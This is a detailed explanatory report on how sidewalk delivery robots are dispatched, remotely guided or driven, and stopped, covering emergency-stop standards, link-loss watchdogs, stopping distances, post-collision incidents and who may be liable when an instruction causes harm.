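# Remote control and emergency stops for sidewalk delivery robots, and who is liable when an instruction causes harm

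## How a delivery robot service works and who can give a robot instructions

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled machine that carries food or parcels over short distances, mostly on sidewalks and crosswalks, at a walking to jogging pace. Most US state laws call it a personal delivery device, or PDD. The robot drives itself for most of a trip, but people still send it out, watch it from a distance, help it through places its software can't handle, and stop it when something goes wrong. These people work for several businesses, and software now sends out some of the robots.

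Four companies come up often. Starship Technologies works mainly on college campuses and in European cities. Serve Robotics split off from Uber in 2021 and focuses on big American cities. Coco Robotics delivers in Los Angeles and other places, and Avride's robots carry Uber Eats orders in Jersey City and Philadelphia.

### The machine

Avride's robot is typical. It has four wheels, stands 33 inches (84 cm) tall, reaches 5 mph and runs for 31 miles on a charge, according to the company's figures in Newsweek's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). It holds up to six pizzas and several bottles of soda. Serve's robots are about the size of a picnic cooler, and Starship's six-wheeled model weighs roughly 35 kg empty.

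The sensors are mostly cameras, often with some way of measuring distance, such as lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) or ultrasound. An onboard computer uses their readings to build a picture of the surroundings and set the robot's path and speed. A modem sends video and status reports over the mobile phone network and receives instructions. The robot can steer around a lamppost without this connection, but a person in another building needs it to help or stop the robot. At 5 mph, the robot travels about 2.2 metres for every second an instruction is delayed.

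One Avride robot has crashed with a cyclist and another with a truck, according to Newsweek. Avride's claim on its website that three layers of sensors put collisions with people and obstacles "out of the question" is therefore false as written.

### One order, from the app to the door

The customer decides very little. Ohio State University's *How to place a robot delivery order* (2021) describes an early campus version of the service. Students looked in the Grubhub app for a restaurant with a robot banner and picked a building entrance that robots could reach, but they had no say in the route. They had ten minutes to collect the food once the robot arrived. If no robot was free, a driver delivered the order.

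The delivery platform, the app company through which the customer orders (such as Uber Eats, DoorDash or Grubhub), normally decides whether a robot or a human courier makes the delivery. It also strongly influences which restaurants take part. Uber automatically enrols restaurants that use its couriers, and owners have to send an email to opt out, according to Uber Eats' *Robot deliveries* guidance for merchants. A restaurant can therefore end up loading robots without having asked for them.

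*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) gives the clearest account of loading. It draws on more than 120 hours in two districts of Seoul, spent walking alongside robots and talking to the people around them, including owners and staff at 15 businesses. Staff acknowledged the robot's arrival, entered preparation times, carried the food outside, loaded it and confirmed the delivery, all in an app separate from the till. If they were slow to open the lid, the app beeped, and then a person or an automated system phoned the shop. When an order was too big for one robot, staff split it and called another with the app's "SOS" function. A café worker alone at the counter could therefore set a second robot moving, which gave staff more control over the fleet than customers had.

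The restaurant's order goes to the operating company, which runs the fleet and employs or contracts the people who supervise it. The company's dispatch software assigns a robot to the order and plans the trip. The order may include very little information. Ottonomy, another robot company, requires only a pickup location and a drop location from a client booking a robot through its programming interface. An order like that doesn't mention a street fair, a torn-up sidewalk or a school that lets out at three along the route, so someone at the operating company has to know about them or the robot has to discover them.

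On the street, the robot's own software sets its speed, steers it around people and makes it wait at crossings. A remote operator, a person who watches, guides or drives robots from a distance, steps in when the robot signals that it needs help or when something on the video looks wrong. One operator may be responsible for several robots at once. It is hard for outsiders to tell how often operators have to step in. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out that Serve has disclosed neither its intervention rate nor the number of trips or miles needed to calculate an accident rate.

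The last group is the field crew, who charge the robots, put them out in the morning and fetch the ones that get stuck. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin found the crew doing much more, in an arrangement they call "staged autonomy." Workers in casual clothes and face masks followed the robots along their routes with phones and handheld controllers, adjusting speed and changing course. They drove the robots by hand to their waiting spots each morning. During handovers they hid in nearby buildings and came out only if a customer couldn't work out how to get the food.

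Other fleets may not work this way. The Seoul districts were state-supported test beds, and a company with hundreds of robots on the street can hardly afford to pay someone to walk behind each one. Still, the finding matters to anyone reconstructing an accident, because a robot that looked autonomous to every witness may have been under a person's manual control at the time.

### Four kinds of instruction

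Suppose a robot leaves a restaurant with two burritos and reaches a corner where a parked van hides the crosswalk.

A dispatch is the instruction that sends a robot on a delivery, and either a person or software can give it. It sets the robot's starting point and destination but leaves nearly everything else undecided. A dispatch can be wrong before the robot moves, for instance if the address lies across a road that no robot should cross.

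The robot can't see past the van, so it waits and requests help. The remote operator checks the camera feed and either confirms that the way is clear or picks a path around the van. This is remote guidance, in which the human answers a question or chooses a path and the robot's software drives. If a child steps out a moment later, the software can still brake, provided its sensors detect the child.

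If guidance isn't enough, for example because the curb ramp is also blocked, the remote operator may take over speed and steering through the network link, using the video to see. This is remote driving. The operator's reaction time now matters at every moment, as does any delay or freeze in the video. The company's design determines whether the robot will still brake for an obstacle while a person is driving.

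A stop is the simplest instruction and the one people most want to be reliable. A person triggers an emergency stop to avert danger, and the robot stays stopped until someone deliberately resets it. The robot triggers a protective stop itself when its sensors or self-checks detect danger. Neither kind of stop is automatically safe, because a robot that halts halfway across the road becomes an obstacle for cars. Engineers therefore use the term "safe state" for the condition a robot should reach after a fault, which may mean clearing the crosswalk before halting.

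An intervention is any occasion on which a remote operator guides, drives or stops a robot. Dispatching a robot doesn't count, even though a bad dispatch may make an intervention necessary. Inaction doesn't count either. If a robot rolls into traffic while its remote operator is busy with another robot, the log will show no intervention, even though the fact that nobody stopped it may be the most important one about the crash.

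### What "operator" means

Engineers use "operator" for a person at the controls, while business reporters use it for the company that runs the service. Cheon and Shin use "field operators" for the workers who follow the robots on foot. Legislators write their own definitions, so in a statute "operator" may mean the company, an individual employee or both. "The operator failed to stop the robot" can therefore mean that a worker was inattentive or that a company ran an unsafe service, and these claims lead to different defendants with very different amounts of money.

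From here on, this report uses three more specific terms instead of "operator" alone. The operating company is the business, and the remote operator is always a person. The statutory operator is whoever a particular law names as the robot's operator, whatever that person or company does in practice.

### How many robots there are

Serve's fleet is the easiest to size because the company is publicly listed and has to publish figures. The often-repeated figure of 2,000 robots is a running total. In its second-quarter results, Serve Robotics (2026) reported deploying more than 2,000 robots across the US since 2021. An average of 792 robots made deliveries each day that quarter, down slightly from 812 the quarter before. Even the 792 includes indoor robots, because Serve bought the hospital-robot company Diligent Robotics in 2026. "Somewhat under 800" is therefore a much better guide than 2,000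 to how many Serve robots a pedestrian might meet or a remote supervision team has to watch.

Those active robots were available for a combined 9,809 hours a day, or about 12.4 hours each, which is a long shift for anyone supervising them. The accounts also show why companies want fewer people per robot, since Serve took in $3.2 million in the quarter but had $12.0 million in direct costs.

The figures for the other companies are rougher. BriefGlance's *Serve's Robot Army*, a summary written around the time Serve passed 2,000 robots in December 2025, lists more than 2,700 robots worldwide for Starship and about 500 active ones for Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot. Avride did not answer when Newsweek asked how many robots it runs in the country.

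Delivery robot fleets are still expanding, and the business relationships behind them keep changing. In December 2026 Serve moved into Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield on Chicago's South Side, an area with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Serve had already added Grubhub to its existing partners, Uber Eats and DoorDash, which The Next Web's *Serve Robotics partners with Grubhub* interpreted as a bet that the robots are worth more than any single app. DoorDash uses Serve and Coco robots and has also built its own, called Dot, which The Robot Report describes as travelling on roads and bike lanes as well as sidewalks. DoorDash is therefore both the platform and the maker of Dot, whereas a Serve robot is made by a company separate from the platform and may deliver for rival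 apps.

Platforms and operating companies can also disagree about how to use the robots. Serve doesn't intend to renew its agreement with Uber in 2027. Axios' *Serve Robotics plots new strategy after breakup with Uber Eats* (2026) reports that Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told investors the two companies had "differing views" on deployment. A platform controls the flow of orders, so it influences where robots go even if it doesn't operate them.

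### Ordering a robot without a platform

In November 2026 Serve launched its AV Delivery Developer Portal, which lets developers, small merchants and AI agents order deliveries directly instead of through the delivery platforms. The portal combines a public programming interface with a set of simulated robots for testing. Serve still controls dispatch, routing, navigation and remote supervision. Newsroom America's *Tesla Opens Cybercab to Private Buyers as Robotics Startups Face Setbacks* (2026) reports these details from the newsletter The Rundown Robotics. According to DonanımHaber's *Teslimat uygulamalarının komisyonlarına robotlu çözüm*, a Turkish report on the launch, the portal is meant to spare small businesses the high commissions that delivery apps charge.

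An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, so a shop's ordering software could now book a robot without a person reviewing that order. As the newsletter describes it, the agent can request a delivery but can't choose the route, steer the robot or override a stop. The bigger change is in who checks the request. Uber Eats decides which restaurants and addresses qualify before an order reaches Serve. When an order comes straight from a merchant's software, Serve is the only established business that can check it before a robot sets out, so Serve has to refuse any foolish request, such as a pickup in the middle of a parade.

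More people and programs can now set a robot in motion, but only the operating company can guide, drive or stop it remotely. People on the street can see little of this, as an accident in Jersey City shows. On October 22, 2025, Conor Shannon was cycling home along Varick Street when, he told Newsweek, an Avride robot darted into the bike lane in front of him. He went over the handlebars, broke his collarbone and was knocked out. He said the robot began to leave and a bystander blocked its way. In May 2026 he was planning to sue Uber and Avride. Avride would not discuss the case, and Uber did not reply to Newsweek's messages.

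When a delivery robot injures someone after entering a bike lane, which person or company is at fault may depend on which instruction, or missing instruction, caused the injury. The robot's software may have chosen the bike lane on its own, or a remote operator may have picked that path or been driving. Someone may have been watching and failed to press stop, or nobody may have been watching.

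## How the robot is stopped, on the spot and from a distance

A delivery robot can stop in four ways. Its own sensors can trigger a protective stop, a person beside it may be able to press an emergency-stop button, a remote operator can send a stop command, and a timer on the robot can stop it when the network link fails. Stops also differ in whether they cut power to the motors, and some robots set off again by themselves after two seconds while others wait for a person.

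### Obstacle detection and the protective stop

Coco's robots have a virtual buffer around them, according to WTOP's *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a Wall-E-like robot* (2026). When a pedestrian steps inside it, the robot's top speed drops, and if the person gets too close, the robot stops. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so a robot that has already slowed to half speed needs only a quarter of the distance to brake.

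Kiwibot's *Emergency Response Plan for the Operations on Stevenson University Campus* (2023) describes in unusual detail what then happens inside the machine. Lidar, distance sensors, a stereo camera and two "cliff" sensors, which detect sudden drops, monitored the robot's surroundings. Detection of a potential collision cut the power to the motors directly. The system automatically alerted a remote supervisor, who had to check the situation and approve a restart before the robot could move again. The company's newer robots may work differently.

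When the laser scanner on the LD-250, an indoor cargo robot, finds an object in its protected zone, the robot stops, then carries on after a two-second delay without human approval, according to ManualsLib's *What to Do in an Emergency*. This is sensible for a sidewalk robot when someone has merely walked past, since waiting for approval after every such stop would badly delay deliveries. But restarting automatically is a bad rule after contact, because the person may be lying just outside the scanner's view.

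Either way, the sensors have to detect the danger. In Jersey City, an Avride robot drove into an active fire scene where crews had strung caution tape at chest height, Battalion Chief Richard Gorman reports in 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*. Firefighters had to stop taking down a 35-foot ladder near power lines. Avride's logistics manager said the robot would have recognised a traffic cone, which sits at the height its sensors cover. Sensors can also miss glass, and Serve now slows its robots near bus shelters after crashes there, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

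Factory engineers don't rely on this kind of detection without proof that it works. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot that had a lidar-based obstacle stop, which was left out of the formal safety case because nobody had established its reliability or its independence from other systems. The safety case used a light curtain instead, a fixed row of beams that stops the robot when something crosses it. A sidewalk has no light curtain, so a delivery robot has to detect obstacles entirely with its onboard sensors.

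The Robot Delivery Association, Japan's industry body for delivery robots, requires collision-avoidance functions to meet a defined reliability level, according to its *遠隔操作型小型車 RDA安全基準等策定状況* (2023). A dedicated international standard, IEC 63281-2-2, is also in draft, according to the association's activity report, *活動報告*. By about mid-2026, the association was describing the draft as in final approval.

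### Stop categories: what happens to the motors

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. In category 0, which Schneider Electric describes as an uncontrolled stop, the motors lose power immediately, and the machine coasts or its mechanical brakes stop it. Category 1 is a controlled stop in which the motors use their power to bring the machine to a standstill and then lose it. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains that category 2 is also a controlled stop, but power stays available afterwards.

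Kiwibot's direct power cut fits category 0. It's simple and doesn't depend on software working correctly, but a robot with unpowered motors can roll down a curb ramp into traffic unless something holds the wheels. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a robot that keeps torque on its motors after someone presses the button, so it doesn't slide on slopes. This works like category 2, and it holds the robot in place only while the battery and motor controller keep working.

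A mechanical brake avoids the problem. Serve Robotics' *Our commitments to accessibility* lists "fail-safe mechanical braking" among the robots' features. Such brakes usually use a spring to clamp the wheel or motor shaft when the power goes off, though Serve doesn't describe its own mechanism.

### The emergency-stop button

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, which both end with power cut to the motors. If the motors still had power, a fault could set the machine moving again. ISO (2006) defined an emergency stop as one started by a single human action on a manually operated device. The button is red, on a yellow background where practicable, according to ISO's *Safety of machinery*.

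The standard covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk (ISO, 2015). An operating company that wanted to leave the button off might try the second exception, arguing that its robot already stops for anyone who stands in front of it. The argument is weak because people need the button when the sensors have missed them.

After someone presses the stop button, the robot must stay stopped until a person restarts it. On an indoor cart robot described in ManualsLib's *LD Cart Transporter User's Guide*, the button latches down, the software gets one second to stop the robot safely, and then the motors lose power. To restart the robot, someone must twist the button to release it and then enable the motors separately. The humanoid robot's designers followed the same principle of "no automatic restart" and required a person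 to acknowledge every stop before the robot could move again.

The second step is important. University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop* warns users of a laboratory robot that it may keep its old destination after the reset and immediately try to reach it. A delivery robot with an undelivered order could easily do the same.

IDEC, a Japanese switch manufacturer, points out that an emergency-stop button mounted on a moving machine is hard to operate. Most people would step out of the way of an approaching robot instead of reaching for it. The button is much more useful once the robot is standing still, shuffling back and forth or pushing against somebody, because pressing it prevents the robot's next movement.

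### The remote stop and the lost link

A remote operator's stop command travels over the mobile network to the robot's computer and from there to the motors. According to Starship's *Emergency Response Plan* (2024), the company's remote assistants can disable a robot this way, and its local staff can disable one at the scene. Diaz writes in *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)* that Serve's operations centres can "pause, reroute, or disable" robots around the clock to support emergency services.

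A paused robot may need only a click to continue, but one disabled in an emergency should stay stopped until someone has checked the scene. Neither Starship nor Diaz explains whether disabling a robot cuts power to its motors or who may switch it back on.

A command can't reach the robot if the link is down, so engineers have the control station send a heartbeat, a short signal that repeats several times a second even when there is nothing new to report. Each signal resets a timer on the robot, called a watchdog, to zero. If the timer reaches a set limit, the timeout, the robot stops without a command.

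Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, describe what can happen without a watchdog. They used gamepads to drive two robotic trash barrels around plazas in New York. In early tests, a robot that went out of range just before receiving the stop command kept driving, because its motor controller kept following the last message it had received. They fixed this by adding a watchdog to the motor controller board, which shut the motors down after one second without a signal, whatever the previous command had been. A researcher then had to clear the lock before the robot could move again. The drivers also had to hold down a button to keep a robot moving, so letting go stopped it.

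With a one-second timeout, a robot travelling at 5 mph covers 2.2 metres after losing its signal before it begins to brake. The rescue robot in *Athena* (2026) cuts its power after 300 milliseconds without a message, in which time a robot at the same speed would travel about 0.7 metres. Its developers switched the wireless stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five settings, one of them through a building wall, and it worked reliably. But the sender was never more than 12 metres away, whereas a delivery robot's signal crosses a public phone network. On such a network, a very short timeout would stop the robot at every brief interruption.

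These timers suit machines that a person is driving. A delivery robot mostly drives itself, so its designers can let it continue when the link drops. Serve's Ali Kashani argued for this some years ago in TechCrunch's *Serve Robotics' new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don't require human assist*. He asked what would happen if a robot needed a human's help to stay safe but the video was delayed or the connection was lost. In areas where Serve had enabled Level 4 autonomy, meaning that under set conditions the robot needs no human to take over, the remote video feed switched off. Serve Robotics' *Safety & Privacy* still advertises "no human safety driver in the loop", although Serve also says its remote operators monitor the robots continuously.

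Kashani is right that no robot should depend on a phone signal to avoid hitting someone. But if a robot keeps driving after it loses its connection, nobody can stop it from a distance. A reasonable compromise would be to let it travel to the nearest safe place and wait there instead of finishing the delivery. In these documents, Serve and Starship give no time limit for driving without a connection, so outsiders can't tell how far their robots would go. Japan's industry standard at least requires companies to specify how much communication delay they will accept.

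### How far a robot travels before it stops

Suppose a robot is moving at speed v, and a time t passes between the danger appearing and the brakes taking hold. The robot covers a distance of v·t in that time. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

*Regulations for the latency time of communication at the remote driving system* (Yusa, 2022) splits the distance in the same way. Remote driving lengthens the delay t in two ways, because the picture takes time to reach the driver and the command takes time to reach the vehicle.

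A robot travelling at 5 mph (2.24 m/s) and braking at an assumed 2 m/s² stops 1.25 metres after it starts braking. If its computer takes 0.1 seconds to react, the robot rolls 0.22 metres before braking, for a total of about 1.5 metres. If a remote operator's reaction and the link delay add up to 1.3 seconds, it rolls 2.9 metres before braking, for a total of about 4.2 metres.

Real robots may do better or worse. Serve designs its robots to brake at roughly 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s², according to Streeter (2026), in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*. Coco's newest model can reach 13 mph on streets and in bike lanes, reports Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*. The same formula gives these distances:

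| Speed and braking rate | Robot reacts in 0.1 s | Remote human and link take 1.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph, 2 m/s² | 1.5 m | 4.2 m |
| 5 mph, 4.9 m/s² | 0.7 m | 3.4 m |
| 13 mph, 2 m/s² | 9.0 m | 16.0 m |
| 13 mph, 4.9 m/s² | 4.0 m | 11.0 m |

Better brakes halve the stopping distance when the robot reacts by itself at 5 mph. They shorten a remote stop much less, because the robot covers most of that distance before the brakes engage. If a robot travelling at 5 mph relies on a remote operator to stop it, it will hit anything that appears less than 2.9 metres ahead before it starts to slow.

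The 1.3-second figure is optimistic because it applies only if the operator is already looking at the right screen. Streeter puts human reaction time at under a second for someone focused and up to two seconds for someone distracted. A robot moving at 5 mph travels 4.5 metres in two seconds, and any network delay adds to that distance.

A remote operator can't stop the robot in time if a child steps out two metres ahead or a cyclist crosses its path at short range. Only the onboard system can react fast enough, and it sometimes doesn't. A remote stop can help with dangers that take several seconds to develop, such as a robot heading toward a rail crossing or about to drive away from a crash.

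Avride has built a warning system for slow dangers of this kind. According to *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), its robots send a camera snapshot every few seconds to an AI model in the cloud, which alerts a remote assistant to things like crime scenes and wet cement. Avride doesn't let the model steer, because the delay would compromise safety. At full speed, a robot would travel 11 metres between pictures taken five seconds apart. The remote assistant needs time too. Gorman complains that a remote override is slow because staff first try to work out how and why the robot got into trouble.

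### When stopping is dangerous

News 12 reports that in January 2026 a robot got stuck on railway tracks in Florida and a train destroyed it. A better obstacle sensor would not have helped, because the robot had to get off the tracks.

Routine stops can also do harm. The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship robots after a student in a wheelchair said that one had trapped her in a curb ramp, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*. The robots apparently waited in the ramps before crossing. Waiting for traffic is correct, but a wheelchair user needs the ramp clear to get off the road.

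In West Hollywood, a Serve robot collided with a man on a mobility scooter, who says the robot had repeatedly cut him off. Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) reports Serve's account that the robot tried to let him pass and then stopped completely. Both accounts can be true, because a robot that stops directly in front of someone is still in their way.

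Ambulance crews face a similar problem, because a robot that stops as a precaution can still block a stretcher. Futurism describes two robots, apparently Serve's, that came face to face beside about half a dozen emergency responders in Hollywood and stood still.

Simulations suggest that braking can itself cause crashes among faster vehicles. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated remotely driven cars that brake to a standstill when they lose their connection. They used about 186,000 starting situations drawn from recorded urban traffic, each with a human driver following behind. Any substantial immediate braking led to high collision rates because the driver behind could not anticipate the lost connection. The researchers aimed to show that such crashes are plausible and did not estimate how often they would happen. The simulation is a poor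 guide to a robot moving at walking pace on a sidewalk, but it is fairly close to the case of a 13 mph robot braking hard in front of a cyclist in a bike lane.

The same paper discusses gentler braking and a "free corridor", a stretch of road ahead that the remote driver keeps clear so that the vehicle can stop within it if the link fails. A delivery robot has a better option, because its own software can drive it. At 5 mph, it can cross a 10-metre road in about 4.5 seconds. If only the link has failed, it is safest for the robot to finish crossing and stop on the far sidewalk, clear of the ramp. If the sensors have failed, driving on blind is worse than stopping, so the robot should halt where it is and call for help while it still can.

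Who resets the stop can matter a lot. Kiwibot's supervisors could drive a robot out of the way when it had become an obstacle, but not if every stop had required someone to twist a button on the machine to reset it.

A simple rule that a robot must stop when it loses its connection can also halt a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled in San Francisco during a power outage, needed human help and slowed emergency services, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. Delivery robots are easier to walk around, but hundreds of them stopped on crosswalks and curb ramps would be a serious problem for anyone in a wheelchair.

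### After a collision

Once a robot has hit someone, it should stay where it is and alert a human, because moving can injure the person again. In Arizona, a Starship robot knocked a woman down, started to drive away and then reversed toward her while she was still on the ground, according to the police report cited in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. A witness told News 12 that after the Jersey City crash, the Avride robot tried to turn and finish its delivery.

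Robomart's *Emergency Response Guide & Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) sets out a better sequence for the company's 2,205-pound road delivery vehicle. When the vehicle detects a collision, it brakes to a full stop and immediately notifies the company's crew. Pressure-sensitive areas on the bumpers and body trigger the stop when pressed with more than a certain force.

Serve's robots also report impacts immediately. A remote supervisor reviews the event and, if necessary, passes it to an incident team that decides whether to fetch the robot. Serve looks for the root cause before sending the robot out again. Streeter doesn't say whether the robot stays still in the meantime. Under Kiwibot's plan, robots stayed blocked until a supervisor approved a restart and a field worker went to check that everyone was safe.

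Before releasing a robot, the supervisor should look through every camera, ask the people nearby whether anyone is hurt or trapped, and clear the old destination. The main exception is a robot on a rail line or in live traffic, which a person should move slowly for a short distance after checking that nobody is under or behind it.

None of this works if the robot doesn't notice the collision. If the force threshold is set high enough that potholes don't trigger it, a light bump that trips an elderly pedestrian may not trigger it either. People at the scene will sometimes be the only ones who know that the robot has hurt somebody, so they need a way to stop it themselves.

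### Who on the street can stop one

Japan requires delivery robots to have a stop button that is easy to operate from the front and the rear, in a colour that stands out from its surroundings, according to *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, an outline from METI, the industry ministry. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和５年４月１日から人や物を運ぶロボットが公道を通行します* (2023) also lists the button as compulsory equipment. Avride's robots in Tokyo should have one, since Rakuten (2025) reports that they passed the industry association's safety standards. Remote operators there are also ready to trigger an emergency stop, according to Rakuten Today's *Rakuten’s robot revolution rolls up on Tokyo*.

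It is much harder to find out whether robots in the United States have an outside stop button. Starship mentions none in its emergency plan, and Serve mentions none in Streeter's article, on its accessibility page or in Diaz's announcement. Kiwibot described a hidden button, but it only opened the lid. Coco and Avride don't appear to have disclosed whether their American sidewalk robots have a stop button. The guide for Avride in the Texas Department of Public Safety's *First Responder Interaction Plan* is about its robotaxis. Some of these robots may well have a stop button, but it is of little use in an emergency if nobody knows about it.

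Most companies offer a way to contact them instead. Serve puts a customer service number on its robots in raised lettering and braille, with staff available during operating hours. Kiwibot displayed a phone number and promised that field staff would arrive within three minutes. Starship provides an identification number and email addresses, which work for complaints but not for stopping a moving robot. Even a phone call is slow, because if it takes 30 seconds to reach someone, a robot moving at 5 mph could travel 67 metres in that time.

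The remaining option is to stand in the robot's way. Sarah Ahern, the Jersey City witness, blocked the Avride robot with her leg and took photographs before it continued. Blocking works because robots stop for obstacles, and it requires no phone or special knowledge. But a person on the ground with a broken collarbone can't do it, and a bystander has to trust the sensors of a machine that has just hit someone. The robot can also drive on once the bystander moves.

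Gorman advises firefighters to use a barrier or a stop gesture, immobilise the robot if necessary, check for battery hazards and move it out of the way. Two people can lift a Starship robot, but Robomart's vehicle is far too heavy for that. Robomart's vehicle has a red external stop button, which the company reserves for police and emergency responders. Robomart also provides a hotline and a QR code that opens the vehicle's insurance and registration details.

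A thief doesn't need a public stop button, because anyone can stop a robot by stepping in front of it. The lock, cameras and location tracking also protect the food and the machine just as well after the button is pressed. Misuse is still the usual worry about such a button, and theft does happen. 404 Media found a case in which a student faced a felony charge for taking a Starship robot.

Pranks are a better objection. A teenager could press a latching button and walk off, leaving the robot stranded, perhaps on a crosswalk, until a field worker arrives, whereas blocking a robot works only while the teenager stays there. Operating companies could reduce this problem by connecting the button to a remote operator. Pressing it would stop the robot and open a voice and video call, and the operator could release the robot after checking that the surroundings were clear. This is less strict than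 factory practice, in which someone resets the button by hand, so a robot that has detected an impact should still wait for someone to come in person.

Police and firefighters may need to move a robot as well as stop it. Japanese law lets police officers do both and requires companies to tell the authorities where the stop button is. Maryland asks companies for their procedures for disabling a robot and publishes the resulting plans, according to the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices*. RapidSOS, an emergency-technology company, offers authorised officials temporary control of a robot to guide it out of danger. Remote control would be useful at a fire with good phone coverage, but it shouldn't replace a stop button, which works without a login or a signal.

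## How a remote operator takes control

If a stopped robot's software can't find a way forward, a remote operator connects to the robot, works out what is happening, solves the problem and returns control to the software. A takeover can fail at any of these steps.

Much of what outsiders know about remote operators' work comes from *Navigating the Last Mile* (Boker, Grimberg and colleagues, 2025), a University of Haifa study based on interviews with 15 industry professionals in five countries. Most were founders, executives or managers. Several worked for companies that sell remote-operation software, and one was head of fleet quality at a company with more than 1,000 robots. None listed remote operator as their job, so the study describes the work as managers and suppliers see it.

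### One takeover, from alert to handback

Suppose a robot meets a construction fence across the sidewalk and finds no other route. It stops and sends an alert. Research & Development World lists construction zones, busy intersections and specific drop-off instructions among the situations in which Coco's remote pilots take control. But a robot can only send an alert if it detects the problem. The Avride robot in Jersey City apparently missed the firefighters' caution tape, so nothing would have triggered an alert. In a case like that, a person has to notice the problem on a video feed.

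The alert joins a queue, and a supervisor or a matching program assigns it to a remote operator. In some centres, one person both watches and controls the robots, while in others the observer isn't allowed to control them and has to pass the problem to a colleague. Separating the jobs lets the observer keep watching the other robots, but it adds a handover while the robot that needs help may be standing in a crosswalk. The connection can also fail when the operator needs it. One interviewee imagined several robots stuck at the same puddle, with so many operators opening camera feeds at once that the video stutters.

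Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a market-research summary, puts Coco's control handoff at under 300 milliseconds, but Sacra doesn't say who measured this or when the timing starts and stops. At best, the figure is the time the system takes to switch over the controls. It can't include the time an operator needs to understand a street scene, because people take roughly 300 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on.

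The operator now has control but may not know why the robot stopped. One executive told Boker and colleagues that gaining control "doesn't mean I understand the situation". Another described driving one robot and then switching to the next with no continuity between them. Coco builds its staffing around such switches. In *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, Rash, the chief executive, tells Asplund that software moves operators between orders and even countries whenever they have downtime. This saves labour, but an operator who was helping a robot in Helsinki a minute ago may not know that a child has just run behind this one in Los Angeles. Replaying the ten seconds before the alert would help, as long as the robot stands still during the replay.

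Next, the operator picks a path around the fence or drives the robot past it. They may hit something outside the camera's view, or misjudge a gap because flat video gives a poor sense of distance.

Returning control to the software can also go wrong. If the software has kept its old route, the robot may turn straight back toward the fence. If the operator thinks the software is driving while the software is waiting for commands, neither is controlling the robot. It is safest for the robot to stand still and display its new route until the operator confirms it. The operator should then watch the first few metres.

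### Where half a second goes

Remote driving delays every reaction. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured the delay with a test car in Luxembourg in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*. They fitted motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's. When the operator turned the wheel, the car's steering wheel followed, and its movement switched on a small light in front of the car's camera. A detector on the operator's screen registered when the light appeared. The median time for the whole loop was 498 milliseconds over a commercial 5G network and 516 over 4G.

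The average delays in the 5G test break down as follows:

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the picture and passes it on | about 120 ms |
| Car's computer prepares and compresses it | about 39 ms |
| Network carries the picture | about 15 ms |
| Operator's computer processes it | about 11 ms |
| Screen displays it | about 8 ms |
| Human reacts | not included |
| Steering wheel registers the operator's movement | about 5 ms |
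| Computers at both ends process the command | about 20 ms |
| Network carries the command | about 10 ms |
| Car's steering responds | about 270 ms |

Provost and colleagues calculated the camera and steering figures by subtracting everything else from the total, so both are estimates. Together they make up nearly 400 of the 499 milliseconds, while the network accounts for about 25. A company that wants a faster response may therefore gain more from a better camera than from switching to 5G. A delivery robot's wheel motors probably respond faster than a car's motorised steering, which would shorten the total.

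The operator's reaction time adds to this delay. If the operator takes 0.8 seconds to react, the total delay is 1.3 seconds, the same as in the remote stopping distances above.

Delays differ between systems. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found that, in an Italian test area, the picture mostly took 150 to 160 milliseconds to get from camera to screen. In Luxembourg, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) found that steering commands could take up to 750 milliseconds to take effect. The researchers considered their car safe to drive remotely below 20 km/h. A sidewalk robot at 5 mph (8 km/h) is well under that limit, while Coco's newest model slightly exceeds it at its top speed of 13 mph (21 km/h). But the limit is a judgement based on about 250 seconds of recorded steering, which is weak evidence for driving anything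 close to pedestrians.

Provost and colleagues' car was parked, but a moving vehicle can have a much worse connection. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) sent camera data and commands over mobile networks while driving about 70 loops through Minneapolis. The median delay for commands was 17 milliseconds. Video was harder to send quickly because it contains far more data. Without strong compression, 29% of the frames from a single front camera took longer than the industry target of 100 milliseconds. One compression method cut this to about 0.5% but reduced picture quality. With three cameras, between 4% and 13% of frames were late, depending on the streaming system.

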